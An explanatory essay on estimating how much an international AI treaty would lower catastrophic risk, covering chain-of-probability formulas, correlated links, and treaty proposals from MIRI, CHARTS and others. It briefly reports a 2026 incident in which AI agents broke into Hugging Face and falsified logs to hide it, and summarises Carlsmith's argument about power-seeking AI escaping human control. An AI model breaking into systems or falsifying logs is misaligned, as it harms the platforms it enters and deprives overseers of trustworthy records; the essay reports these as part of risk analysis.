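# Estimating how much an international AI treaty would reduce risk: adoption, compliance and effectiveness

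## What the chain of probabilities estimates

Under an international treaty on advanced AI, states would limit how they and their companies develop the most capable AI systems, and would let other states check that they comply. No such treaty has been concluded, though researchers have drafted several. Its main purpose would be to make an AI catastrophe less likely, whether people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to build weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to say how much less likely, partly because sceptics object at different points. Some doubt that the United States and China would ever sign. Others expect them to sign and cheat, or think the limits would miss whatever makes AI dangerous. In a chain estimate, the estimator assigns a probability to each step between drafting the treaty and reducing the risk, then multiplies the probabilities together.

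Proposed treaties differ a good deal in what they would require of states. The strictest of the well-developed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, inspect mid-sized ones, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to police. Anyone holding AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

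*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let development continue by default. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test AI models, would audit each model above a computation threshold during its development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure work on the model paused.

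Collaborative Handling of Artificial Intelligence Risks with Training Standards (CHARTS), a 2023 proposal, falls between the two. It would require the US and China to ban training runs that seem likely to produce powerful systems with unintended goals, and to keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement. An executive agreement between the two governments might be enough, without a formal treaty.

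All three designs need both the US and China, but the estimates for each would differ. MIRI's draft would require the most of states, which presumably makes them less likely to sign it, but it would reduce risk more than the others if everyone complied. A chain estimate therefore has to be for one specified agreement, because a probability that states will sign "an AI treaty" in general isn't useful.

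### From signature to compliance

Signature is a state's formal statement that it intends to join a treaty, and usually does not bind the state to the terms. Ratification is the state's final consent to be bound, and often requires a vote in the legislature. A US president, for example, can sign a treaty alone but can ratify it only after two thirds of the voting senators agree. The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, when it meets the conditions in its text, usually a set number of ratifications. The states it binds are its parties. An executive agreement does not need the Senate vote, so an agreement like CHARTS might enter into force almost automatically after signature.

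Parties can also leave a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, allows a party to withdraw under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and recommends four months' notice for an AI limit, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. A state that withdraws with proper notice has not violated the treaty, but the limit no longer binds it. The estimate must therefore count a treaty as "in force" only if it stays in force for the whole period in question, or be made year by year.

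Compliance means that the parties do what the treaty requires, whether or not the treaty is the reason. A state that never wanted a giant training run complies with a ban on them without effort. Verification means checking compliance through satellite images, inspections of data centres, registers of chips and interviews with researchers. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI draft, explains the need for verification with a hypothetical case in which China announces that its citizens have handed in their AI chips and US officials have no way of knowing whether they did.

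### Baseline risk

Baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe over a stated period if there is no agreement. The number is meaningless without the period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival AI powers, treats catastrophe as a monthly hazard, the chance that it happens this month given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over one year and about 45% over five.

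The most often quoted figure does not quite fit the definition. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least that probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. But the survey question assumed that someone had already built AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, so estimating the risk over the next ten years also requires the probability that such AI is built in that time. It is also unclear what the respondents assumed about regulation.

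The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, and domestic rules that cap each company's risk reduce it to about 40%. Gan treats these figures as illustrative inputs, not estimates, and also runs the model with 25%. If the scenario were right and governments would pass those domestic rules even without a treaty, the baseline for judging a treaty would be about 40%. Starting from 75% would credit the treaty with about 35 percentage points of risk reduction that national law would have achieved anyway.

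### The formula

Each step in the chain is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, suppose your first train is on time 80% of the time, and you make your connection 90% of the time when it is on time and 20% of the time when it is late. The chance that the first train is on time and you make the connection is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. You make the connection on 76% of all journeys, but multiplying 0.8 by that figure would give the wrong answer, 61%, because the 76% includes journeys when the first train is late.

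The same care applies to treaties. The number that belongs after "signed" is the chance that an agreement enters into force among agreements that states have signed, which should be higher than the chance for any draft somebody has written. With that settled, the chain is:

**risk reduction = baseline risk × P(signed) × P(in force, given signed) × P(complied with, given in force) × effectiveness**

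or, in letters, ΔR = R₀ × s × f × c × e, where

- ΔR is the fall in the probability of catastrophe over the period, in percentage points, that comes from pursuing the agreement;
- R₀ is the baseline risk over the same period;
- s is the probability that the states the agreement needs, at least the US and China in all three proposals, sign it;
- f is the probability that it then enters into force and stays there;
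- c is the probability that the parties then comply;
- e is effectiveness, the share of the baseline risk that disappears if the agreement is in force and the parties comply. If risk in that case is r(comply), then e = (R₀ − r(comply)) / R₀.

In an example with invented numbers, the baseline risk is 10%, s = 0.3, f = 0.7, c = 0.6 and e = 0.5. The agreement then reaches full compliance with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 12.6%. Full compliance removes half of the baseline risk, or 5 percentage points, so the expected reduction is 0.126 × 5 = 0.63 percentage points.

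The estimate of effectiveness, e, must account for everything that happens outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues guess that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–China deal without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". In the second case, e is low over a ten-year period even if the parties comply perfectly. Finke also assumes that some states with modest AI capabilities stay out while the NATO states and China sign. An estimator can account for these outsiders by requiring more signatories, which lowers s, or by accepting fewer, which lowers e, but lowering both for the same outsiders counts the problem twice.

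### The tree behind the formula

The formula implicitly assumes that risk stays exactly at the baseline unless every step succeeds. But an agreement can fail in several ways, some more dangerous than others. The table keeps the invented probabilities from above, adds a 50% chance that other parties notice a violation, and gives each outcome its own level of risk, also invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Risk in that outcome | Contribution to total risk |
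| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States never sign | 1 − s = 0.70 | 10% | 7.00 |
| States sign, but the agreement never takes force | s(1 − f) = 0.09 | 9% | 0.81 |
| In force, and the parties comply | sfc = 0.126 | 5% | 0.63 |
| In force, a party violates it, others notice | sf(1 − c)d = 0.042 | 8% | 0.34 |
| In force, a party violates it, nobody notices | sf(1 − c)(1 − d) = 0.042 | 12% | 0.50 |

Here d is the probability that others detect a violation within a stated time, given that one has occurred. The contributions add up to 9.28%, so the reduction is 0.72 percentage points instead of 0.63. If every risk except the one for compliance is set to 10%, the tree reduces to the formula.

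People will disagree about the risk levels. A signed agreement that never enters into force could still lower risk a little if governments act on parts of it. Scher and colleagues suggest a staged start with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could survive the failure of the full agreement. If other parties notice a violation, the outcome depends on how they respond. Under the MIRI draft, they can move from diplomacy to sanctions and then to disrupting the offending project. In Gan's model, the other government restarts its own development if that is worth the extra cost and risk, which would return the world to something like the earlier race, perhaps some months later.

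The estimate for a hidden violation is 12%, above the baseline, because a covert project might face less outside scrutiny while the states that comply stop advancing. If the project is small and slow, though, the right figure could be well under 10%. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may one day have to weigh a rival's secret project against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

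### Why detection is not another factor

Including d, the probability that inspectors would detect a violation, in the chain makes the estimate too low. With d at 0.5, R₀ × s × f × c × d × e gives about 0.32 instead of 0.63. This implies that the agreement does nothing in half of the cases where every party complies, even though there is no violation to detect in those cases.

A detection probability assumes that someone is cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which discusses chips with built-in means of proving how their owners use them, gives an example. If inspectors test one device in a thousand and a cheater slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That 63% applies only if the compromised devices exist, and it does not reduce anything if they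 don't.

Detection affects the estimate in two other ways. In the lower rows of the table, it moves probability from the unnoticed violation to the noticed one. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 and changing nothing else lifts the total reduction from 0.72 to 0.82. Detection also deters violations, so c depends on d. Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter attacks they can detect, through various kinds of retaliation, and Gan's condition for a workable pause is that the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Detection may have some deterrent effect even without strong penalties. Finke, who assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, thinks the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation, which an unnoticed violation doesn't cause. If better detection also raised compliance from 0.6 to 0.8 in the example,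 the reduction would reach 0.98.

Multiplying c by d discounts twice for weak inspections. An estimate of compliance already reflects the chance of getting caught, whether it is based on the record of past treaties or on a judgement about what the US and China would do under inspection. If inspections are weak, c should be low for that reason, and multiplying by a low d counts the weak inspections again.

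Noticing a violation helps only if there is still time to respond, and Gan argues that this time shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. In the model's main example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader if it breaks the agreement at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it does so two years in. Inspectors who take eight months to find a secret project would therefore be in time at the start of the pause but too late two years in. In the tree, violations found too late belong with the unnoticed ones.

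### What the estimate leaves out

ΔR is a change in a probability, so it doesn't include a treaty's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement has large ones: it gives up beneficial AI capabilities, surrenders the US lead, exposes sensitive information to inspectors, hurts industry and financial markets, and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse (fewer, they think, than the present course does). In his talk, Scher compared the market for the ozone-depleting chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol, on the order of $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The ratio means little because a market's size and a company's value are different measures, but the stakes for industry are plainly much larger with AI.

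ΔR does not include the value of avoiding catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but that is a claim about R₀. Someone deciding whether to pursue a treaty needs to know what a reduction of 0.72 percentage points is worth and what the treaty would cost. For a person who counts the loss of all future generations, the reduction may be worth almost any economic price, while a finance ministry with a ten-year horizon could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same probabilities.

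A treaty can create dangers. If enforcing it led to an attack on another country's data centres and then to a war, an estimator who counts only catastrophes caused by AI would leave the war out of every row of the table, and would have to count it separately as one of the treaty's downsides.

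## Probability theory: how multiplying uncertain links shrinks the answer

No step in the invented example looked hopeless, yet signature, entry into force and compliance all happened together only 12.6% of the time. The more links a chain has, the faster the product falls:

| Probability of each link | Three links | Five links | Seven links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
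| 0.6 | 21.6% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 59.0% | 47.8% |

An estimator who splits signature into "the US signs" and "China signs, given that the US does" has five links: those two, entry into force, compliance and effectiveness. If every link is 0.5, the product is about 3%. If every link is 0.6, it is about 8%, or 2.5 times as large. Few people could justify choosing 0.5 over 0.6 for any one link, so two estimators can roughly agree on every link and still reach very different final estimates.

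If the errors in different links are independent, they partly cancel. Suppose each link is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning its true value could easily be half the estimate or double it. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent, similar-sized errors grows with the square root of how many there are. The product of five such links is therefore uncertain by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, so an estimate of 3% represents a range of roughly 0.6% to 14%. If all five errors ran in the same direction, the factor would be 32, so dependence between links matters a lot. The calculation is rough for links with high probabilities, since a probability of 0.7 can't double.

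### Which link matters most

A 1% change in any link changes the product by 1%. In the example, moving signature from 0.3 to 0.303 raises the risk reduction by as much as moving compliance from 0.6 to 0.606. So the arithmetic alone doesn't make any link, even the smallest, more important than the others.

One poorly known link can cause most of the uncertainty in the product. If the probability of signature is uncertain by a factor of 3 (anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9) and each of four other links by a factor of 1.3, signature accounts for about four fifths of the variance of the logarithm of the product. The product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.4, and perfect knowledge of the other four links would only cut that to 3, so research on them would barely narrow the estimate.

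A link can also matter most because somebody can change it, and the link that contributes most of the uncertainty may be one that nobody can change much. Raising the probability of entry into force from 0.7 to 1 would increase the product by 43%, while raising the probability of signature from 0.3 to 1 would more than triple it. But if a year of diplomacy would raise signature only to 0.33, and the same money spent on inspection technology would raise compliance from 0.6 to 0.75, the money is better spent on inspections, which would increase the product by 25% rather than 10%.

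### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, makes his case with a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. The two remaining stages at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

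Yudkowsky argues that Silver had not really imagined the world in which Trump passed the first four stages. Silver knew that the probabilities had to be conditional, but it is much harder to update far enough on a hypothetical success than on one that has happened. The evidence did arrive in stages. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did Data Journalism Lose* (2016), an observer could have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. Similarly, someone who puts treaty compliance at 0.4 may be thinking of the US and China as they are today, when the estimate should be for a US and a China that had enough reason to sign and ratify.

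People also dislike assigning probabilities close to 1. The market price of 75% implied something like an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Both figures sound reckless to someone who has read about overconfidence. If the right probability for each of five links is 0.95, the product is 77%, but an estimator who writes 0.85 out of modesty gets 44%. An estimator could easily make the same mistake by setting too low a probability that an executive agreement enters into force.

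The other problem is that some stages turn out to be optional. Trump collected so many delegates that the "Endgame" fight at the convention never took place. Entry into force may also be partly optional in a treaty chain, so the tree has a separate row for agreements that are signed but not ratified.

A single nomination can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, because events with a 2% probability do happen. The Arbital article also says that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. Yudkowsky still calls the approach "a doomed methodology", which seems too strong as a general verdict on multiplying conditional probabilities. The multiplication is valid, so any error must lie in the probabilities or in the list of stages.

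Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had to answer this worry about his own chain. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates what a treaty estimator would call the baseline risk, for the period up to 2070. His premises, each conditional on the ones before, are:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%);
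- there are strong incentives to build them (80%);
- systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that will (40%);
- some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage (65%);
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%);
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5%. He accepts that a long list of premises can push an estimate down, and that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, so he would add a percentage point or two. He defends the long list because a short argument can hide steps that still have to happen. As a check, he compressed the six premises into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps and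 had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

His result ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Modest changes to the premises could account for an increase of that size, since raising each of the first five by about 15% (from 65% to 75%, say, or 40% to 46%) is enough to double the product.

### What the experiments found

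Yudkowsky argues that chains give answers that are too low, whereas psychologists have found that people who judge a sequence of events by feel tend to overestimate its probability. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags, replacing each marble after it was drawn. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which happens 48% of the time, to betting on one red from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. The odds in each pair of bets differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but little about its size.

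Professional forecasters make a related mistake. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test on 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's typical answer was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the second event can't be more likely than the first. A vivid story about an AI accident that leads to a summit and then a treaty could mislead people in the same way, and writing out the links is a good protection against this.

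How an estimator divides up an event also affects the answer. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a death had various causes. The students gave "natural causes" 58% on average, but their figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. "Unnatural causes" got 32% as a single category and 53% when split into accident, homicide and the rest. Well over 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so splitting the categories made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. A treaty chain lists ways to fail in detail, which probably makes failure seem more likely. A list of all the events that might lead governments to negotiate would make signature seem more likely.

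Adding routes can inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* argues. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a treaty, each with a true probability of 1%, but an estimator who is uncomfortable with such small numbers gives each one 5%. The estimated chance that at least one succeeds is then 40%, when it should be just under 10%.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when breaking an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They first reanalysed two earlier studies in which people either guessed a quantity directly or estimated its components and multiplied them. Decomposition helped on nine problems where the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but not on the six others. They then ran new experiments, with 280 people making 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and found the same pattern, with decomposition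 often making estimates worse on the easier problems. This fits the arithmetic, since a product with a spread of 4.7 improves only on a direct guess that is worse than that. The evidence applies only loosely to treaties, though, because these quantities had known answers, and the probability that China will comply with an AI treaty does not.

### The mean and the median of a product

So far each link has been a single number, but an estimator is usually unsure what the number should be. In an extreme case, each of five independent links is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The average value of each link is 0.5, so the average of the product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1%. The median is only 0.9%, meaning the product is as likely to be below 0.9% as above it. The product falls below its mean about 73% of the time. A single link near 0 makes the product small, but a large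 product requires all five links to be high, so most combinations give small numbers and a few large ones pull up the mean.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used this effect to explain why we see no alien civilisations. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have intelligent life at about 100 of them, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy has no intelligent life 21% of the time.

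They then did the same with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets with life. Their estimate had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Nearly all of the spread came from one factor, the rate at which life begins, which they thought uncertain by some 200 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, there was a 41% chance that the expected number was below one.

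One objection was that the factors might rise and fall together. Häggström and Verendel had shown that enough correlation would affect a related argument. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found a modest effect. Another critic doubted the equation itself because life might begin somewhere other than on a planet, and no range of values for the factors can account for a wrong list of factors.

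A treaty estimate should use the mean, because the question is how much the treaty lowers the probability of catastrophe, and that requires averaging over all the values the links might take. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know how likely it is that there are no civilisations, and an average of 27 million gives almost no information about that. If the links are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so putting the average value of each link into the formula gives the right answer without simulation.

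### Froolow's reanalysis of Carlsmith's chain

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates posted under the name Froolow, applied the Fermi method to AI risk and reached a much lower number than most people in the field. The version submitted to a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, starts from a survey of 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. They gave probabilities for a six-step version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes advanced AI gets built. Multiplying the group's average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then picked a random respondent's answer for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so very low values pull it down a long way. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%.

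Commenters objected to the choice of average. One gave the example of a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with no way to tell which. The chance of two heads is either 1% or 49%, so the right probability for betting is the arithmetic mean, 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that wins $80 on two heads and otherwise loses $20 is worth taking at 25%, but someone relying on the 9% figure would turn it down.

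Others objected to mixing answers from different people. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest, and drawing each step from a different person removes that correlation. When Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. A few very low answers also pulled the headline figure down considerably. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

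Froolow conceded that correlation was the strongest objection, but thought it too small to overturn the result, and only weakly preferred the geometric mean. Froolow's main point was how widely the risk is spread around the average. Froolow compared this to a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, where the risk is really 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and about 1% if someone else did. The average doesn't tell the owner what to do, so finding out who did the wiring is worth a lot. Similarly, if a treaty has a 3% chance of working and most of that chance comes from worlds in which China would accept inspectors, a few months of quiet talks about inspections could change the estimate more than any amount of work on the other links.

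## Probability theory: links that rise and fall together

Some respondents in Froolow's survey were pessimistic about every step, so their answers weren't independent. Events in the world also make the links of a treaty chain depend on each other. An accident that frightened governments into signing an agreement would also give them a reason to comply with it. The accident would be a common cause, a condition that affects several links at once. Multiplying average probabilities ignores common causes, so the result can be too low or too high.

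### An alarmed world and an indifferent one

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI alarms most governments within ten years and a 70% chance that they stay indifferent. In the table, "adoption" covers both signature and entry into force, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Alarmed (0.3) | Indifferent (0.7) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.215 |
| Compliance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
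| Effectiveness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Product of the column | 28.8% | 0.6% | 4.45% |

Multiplying the average values of the links gives 4.45%. The correct method is to multiply the links within each world and then average the results, which gives 0.3 × 28.8% + 0.7 × 0.6% = 9.1%, about twice as much.

The average compliance of 0.45 is misleading because it gives a 70% weight to the indifferent world, where governments rarely adopt the agreement. Governments adopt it in 21.5% of all cases, and the alarmed world accounts for 18 of those 21.5 percentage points, or 84%. Average compliance is therefore 0.72 where the agreement has been adopted. By the same reasoning, effectiveness is 0.59 where states have adopted the agreement and comply with it.

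The mean of a product of two quantities is the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. With two possible worlds, the covariance is p(1 − p) × (gap in one link) × (gap in the other), where p is the probability of the alarmed world. For adoption and compliance, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.058. The chance that states adopt the agreement and comply is then 0.097 + 0.058 = 15.5%, rather than the 9.7% obtained by multiplying the means alone.

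The alarmed world supplies 95% of the total, so work that helps there is worth the most. Doubling adoption in the indifferent world, from 0.05 to 0.1, adds only 0.4 points to the 9.1% total. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 in the alarmed world, perhaps by having a good draft ready, adds 1.4 points.

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors face a similar problem, since one earthquake can break several pumps at once. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) developed a method for treating such dependence in earthquake studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The engineers' estimates can also depend on each other, which guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, calls the "state-of-knowledge correlation". Suppose two identical pumps have the same failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Squaring the 5% average gives a 0.25% chance that both fail, but the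 right figure is 0.41%, the average of 0.01% and 0.81%. Similarly, an estimator who misjudges how the Chinese government feels about inspectors will be wrong in the same direction about whether China will sign and whether it will comply.

### A strict text and a weak one

Links can also move in opposite directions. Leaving compliance aside, suppose negotiators are equally likely to propose a strict text, with a 0.1 chance of adoption and an effectiveness of 0.7, or a weak text, with a 0.5 chance of adoption and an effectiveness of 0.1. Multiplying average adoption (0.3) by average effectiveness (0.4) gives 12%. But the strict text yields 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% and the weak one 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, so the correct figure is their average, 6%. The difference is the covariance, 0.25 × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.06. Five out of six adopted texts are weak, so average effectiveness among adopted texts is only 0.2.

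This mistake is easy to make when different experts supply the numbers. A diplomat estimating whether states would adopt "an AI treaty" probably pictures a text they might sign, while a technical researcher estimating its effectiveness pictures one that would work. If the diplomat answers 0.5 and the researcher 0.7, the product is 35%, although neither text has an expected risk reduction above 7%.

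### What moves the links

A serious accident would probably raise signature, entry into force and compliance together. Oliver Guest, who wrote the CHARTS proposal, calls the moment when policymakers start to take the danger seriously a "risk awareness moment". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith suggests that frightening failures could lead to globally coordinated bans that would otherwise seem impossible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 9/11 attacks as signs that even rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. An accident might do less for effectiveness, because governments may restrict whatever caused it and leave the greater danger alone. Carlsmith says that nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in nuclear power that plausibly did more harm than good.

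Other governments also have to believe that the accident happened. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one state reported rogue behaviour by an AI system without proof, others might suspect a trick to make them too cautious.

Alarming AI incidents have so far led to only modest international cooperation. The Voice of America article *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. After a summit in late September, the US and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most the relationship allows. Reaching the adoption figure of 0.6 in the example would presumably take a much worse accident.

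Greater danger may not always improve compliance, because a government that finds racing too dangerous can't credibly threaten to race. Gan tests this with a scenario in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk. If the leader caught the follower cheating early in the pause, it would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower could therefore cheat without retaliation until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement is worth its monitoring cost for only a few days.

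Alarm can also fade, and a treaty that prevents accidents may weaken the case for staying in it. Finke treats a lack of incidents as weak evidence for relaxing the limits, and notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents.

Better relations between the US and China would make signing and compliance more likely. They would probably also lower the baseline risk, since governments that trust each other have less reason to race. A treaty may therefore be most likely when there is least risk for it to reduce. Bad relations also hurt domestic regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a report that tech lobbyists seem to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict rules would let China take the lead from the US.

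Two countries can be friendly and still too evenly matched for an agreement. In Gan's main example, both countries gain from the agreement until month 18.9 of the pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either side would pay, so the countries would never start the pause. McGuire says China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

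Better verification technology also raises signature and compliance together. In Gan's main example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. Treating the links as independent therefore understates the value of research on inspections. In the earlier comparison with diplomacy, better inspections increased the product by 25% through compliance alone. If they also raised signature from 0.3 to 0.36 by persuading more states to sign, the increase would be 50%.

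Verification may affect how much an accident helps a treaty get signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries have to shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. Both the US and China would then like to stop, but each worries that the other will race ahead. Alarm would make them far more likely to sign if inspections were ready than if they weren't. Better technology could also make a treaty more effective. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would block forbidden work even after being smuggled abroad.

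If advanced AI arrives soon, most links get weaker. Governments have less time to sign and ratify anything, and Carlsmith notes that fast progress leaves less time to learn from failures. States are also less likely to comply, because they benefit from cheating sooner. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months, compared with month 18.9 if it doubles every six. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. The effect on signature is less certain, because fast progress could frighten governments into acting sooner. Since the baseline risk over the next ten years is also higher if timelines are short, multiplying the average risk by the average strength of each link will tend to overestimate how much a treaty reduces risk.

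Negotiators can make signature more likely by weakening the text, but this makes the treaty less effective, as in the example. Game theorists have studied this trade-off at length. A weak text probably also raises compliance, because easy terms are easier to keep. If compliance is 0.5 with the strict text and 0.8 with the weak one, the expected risk reduction is 3.5% for the strict text and 4% for the weak one, so the order reverses. Inspections involve a similar trade-off. In Gan's main example, by month 24 of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

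### Baseline risk differs between worlds

Worlds that get a treaty also differ from other worlds in how dangerous AI is. Suppose the baseline risk in the alarm example averages 10%. If governments became alarmed for good reasons, the baseline might be 17% in the alarmed world and 7% in the indifferent one. The agreement then lowers the risk by 0.3 × 28.8% × 17% + 0.7 × 0.6% × 7%, or 1.50 percentage points. But alarmed governments and companies might make AI much safer without any treaty. With a baseline of 3% in the alarmed world and 13% in the indifferent one, the reduction is only 0.31 points. Using 10% for both worlds gives 0.91 points. Both effects are probably real, since an accident is evidence of danger and also a reason for domestic rules, but it's hard to know which would be stronger.

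Comparing the risk in worlds with and without a treaty can therefore mislead. With baselines of 17% and 7%, the average risk is 6.6% in worlds where states adopt the agreement and comply, and 8.5% in worlds where they never adopt it, a difference of 1.9 points. But the complying worlds would have had a risk of 16.3% without the agreement, so the agreement removed 9.7 points there. A forecaster who gives one probability of catastrophe "if there is a treaty" and another "if there isn't" is making the 1.9-point comparison.

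Using someone's overall estimate of AI risk as the baseline causes a smaller error, because the estimate already accounts for the chance of a treaty. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a treaty that would halve it. The baseline risk without a treaty, R₀, then satisfies 0.8R₀ + 0.2 × 0.5R₀ = 10%, so R₀ is about 11.1%.

### Estimating links that move together

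One remedy, already part of the chain formula, is to estimate each link only for cases in which the earlier links held. In the alarm example, this means multiplying 0.215, 0.72 and 0.59, which gives 9.1% without any mention of alarm. The arithmetic is easy, but raising compliance from 0.45 to 0.72 because a treaty exists takes the kind of hypothetical updating that Yudkowsky thinks people do badly. Conditional figures also don't show the reason for their values. If the chance of alarm turned out to be 0.1, the estimator would have to work out all three again, and they would become 0.105, 0.59 and 0.56.

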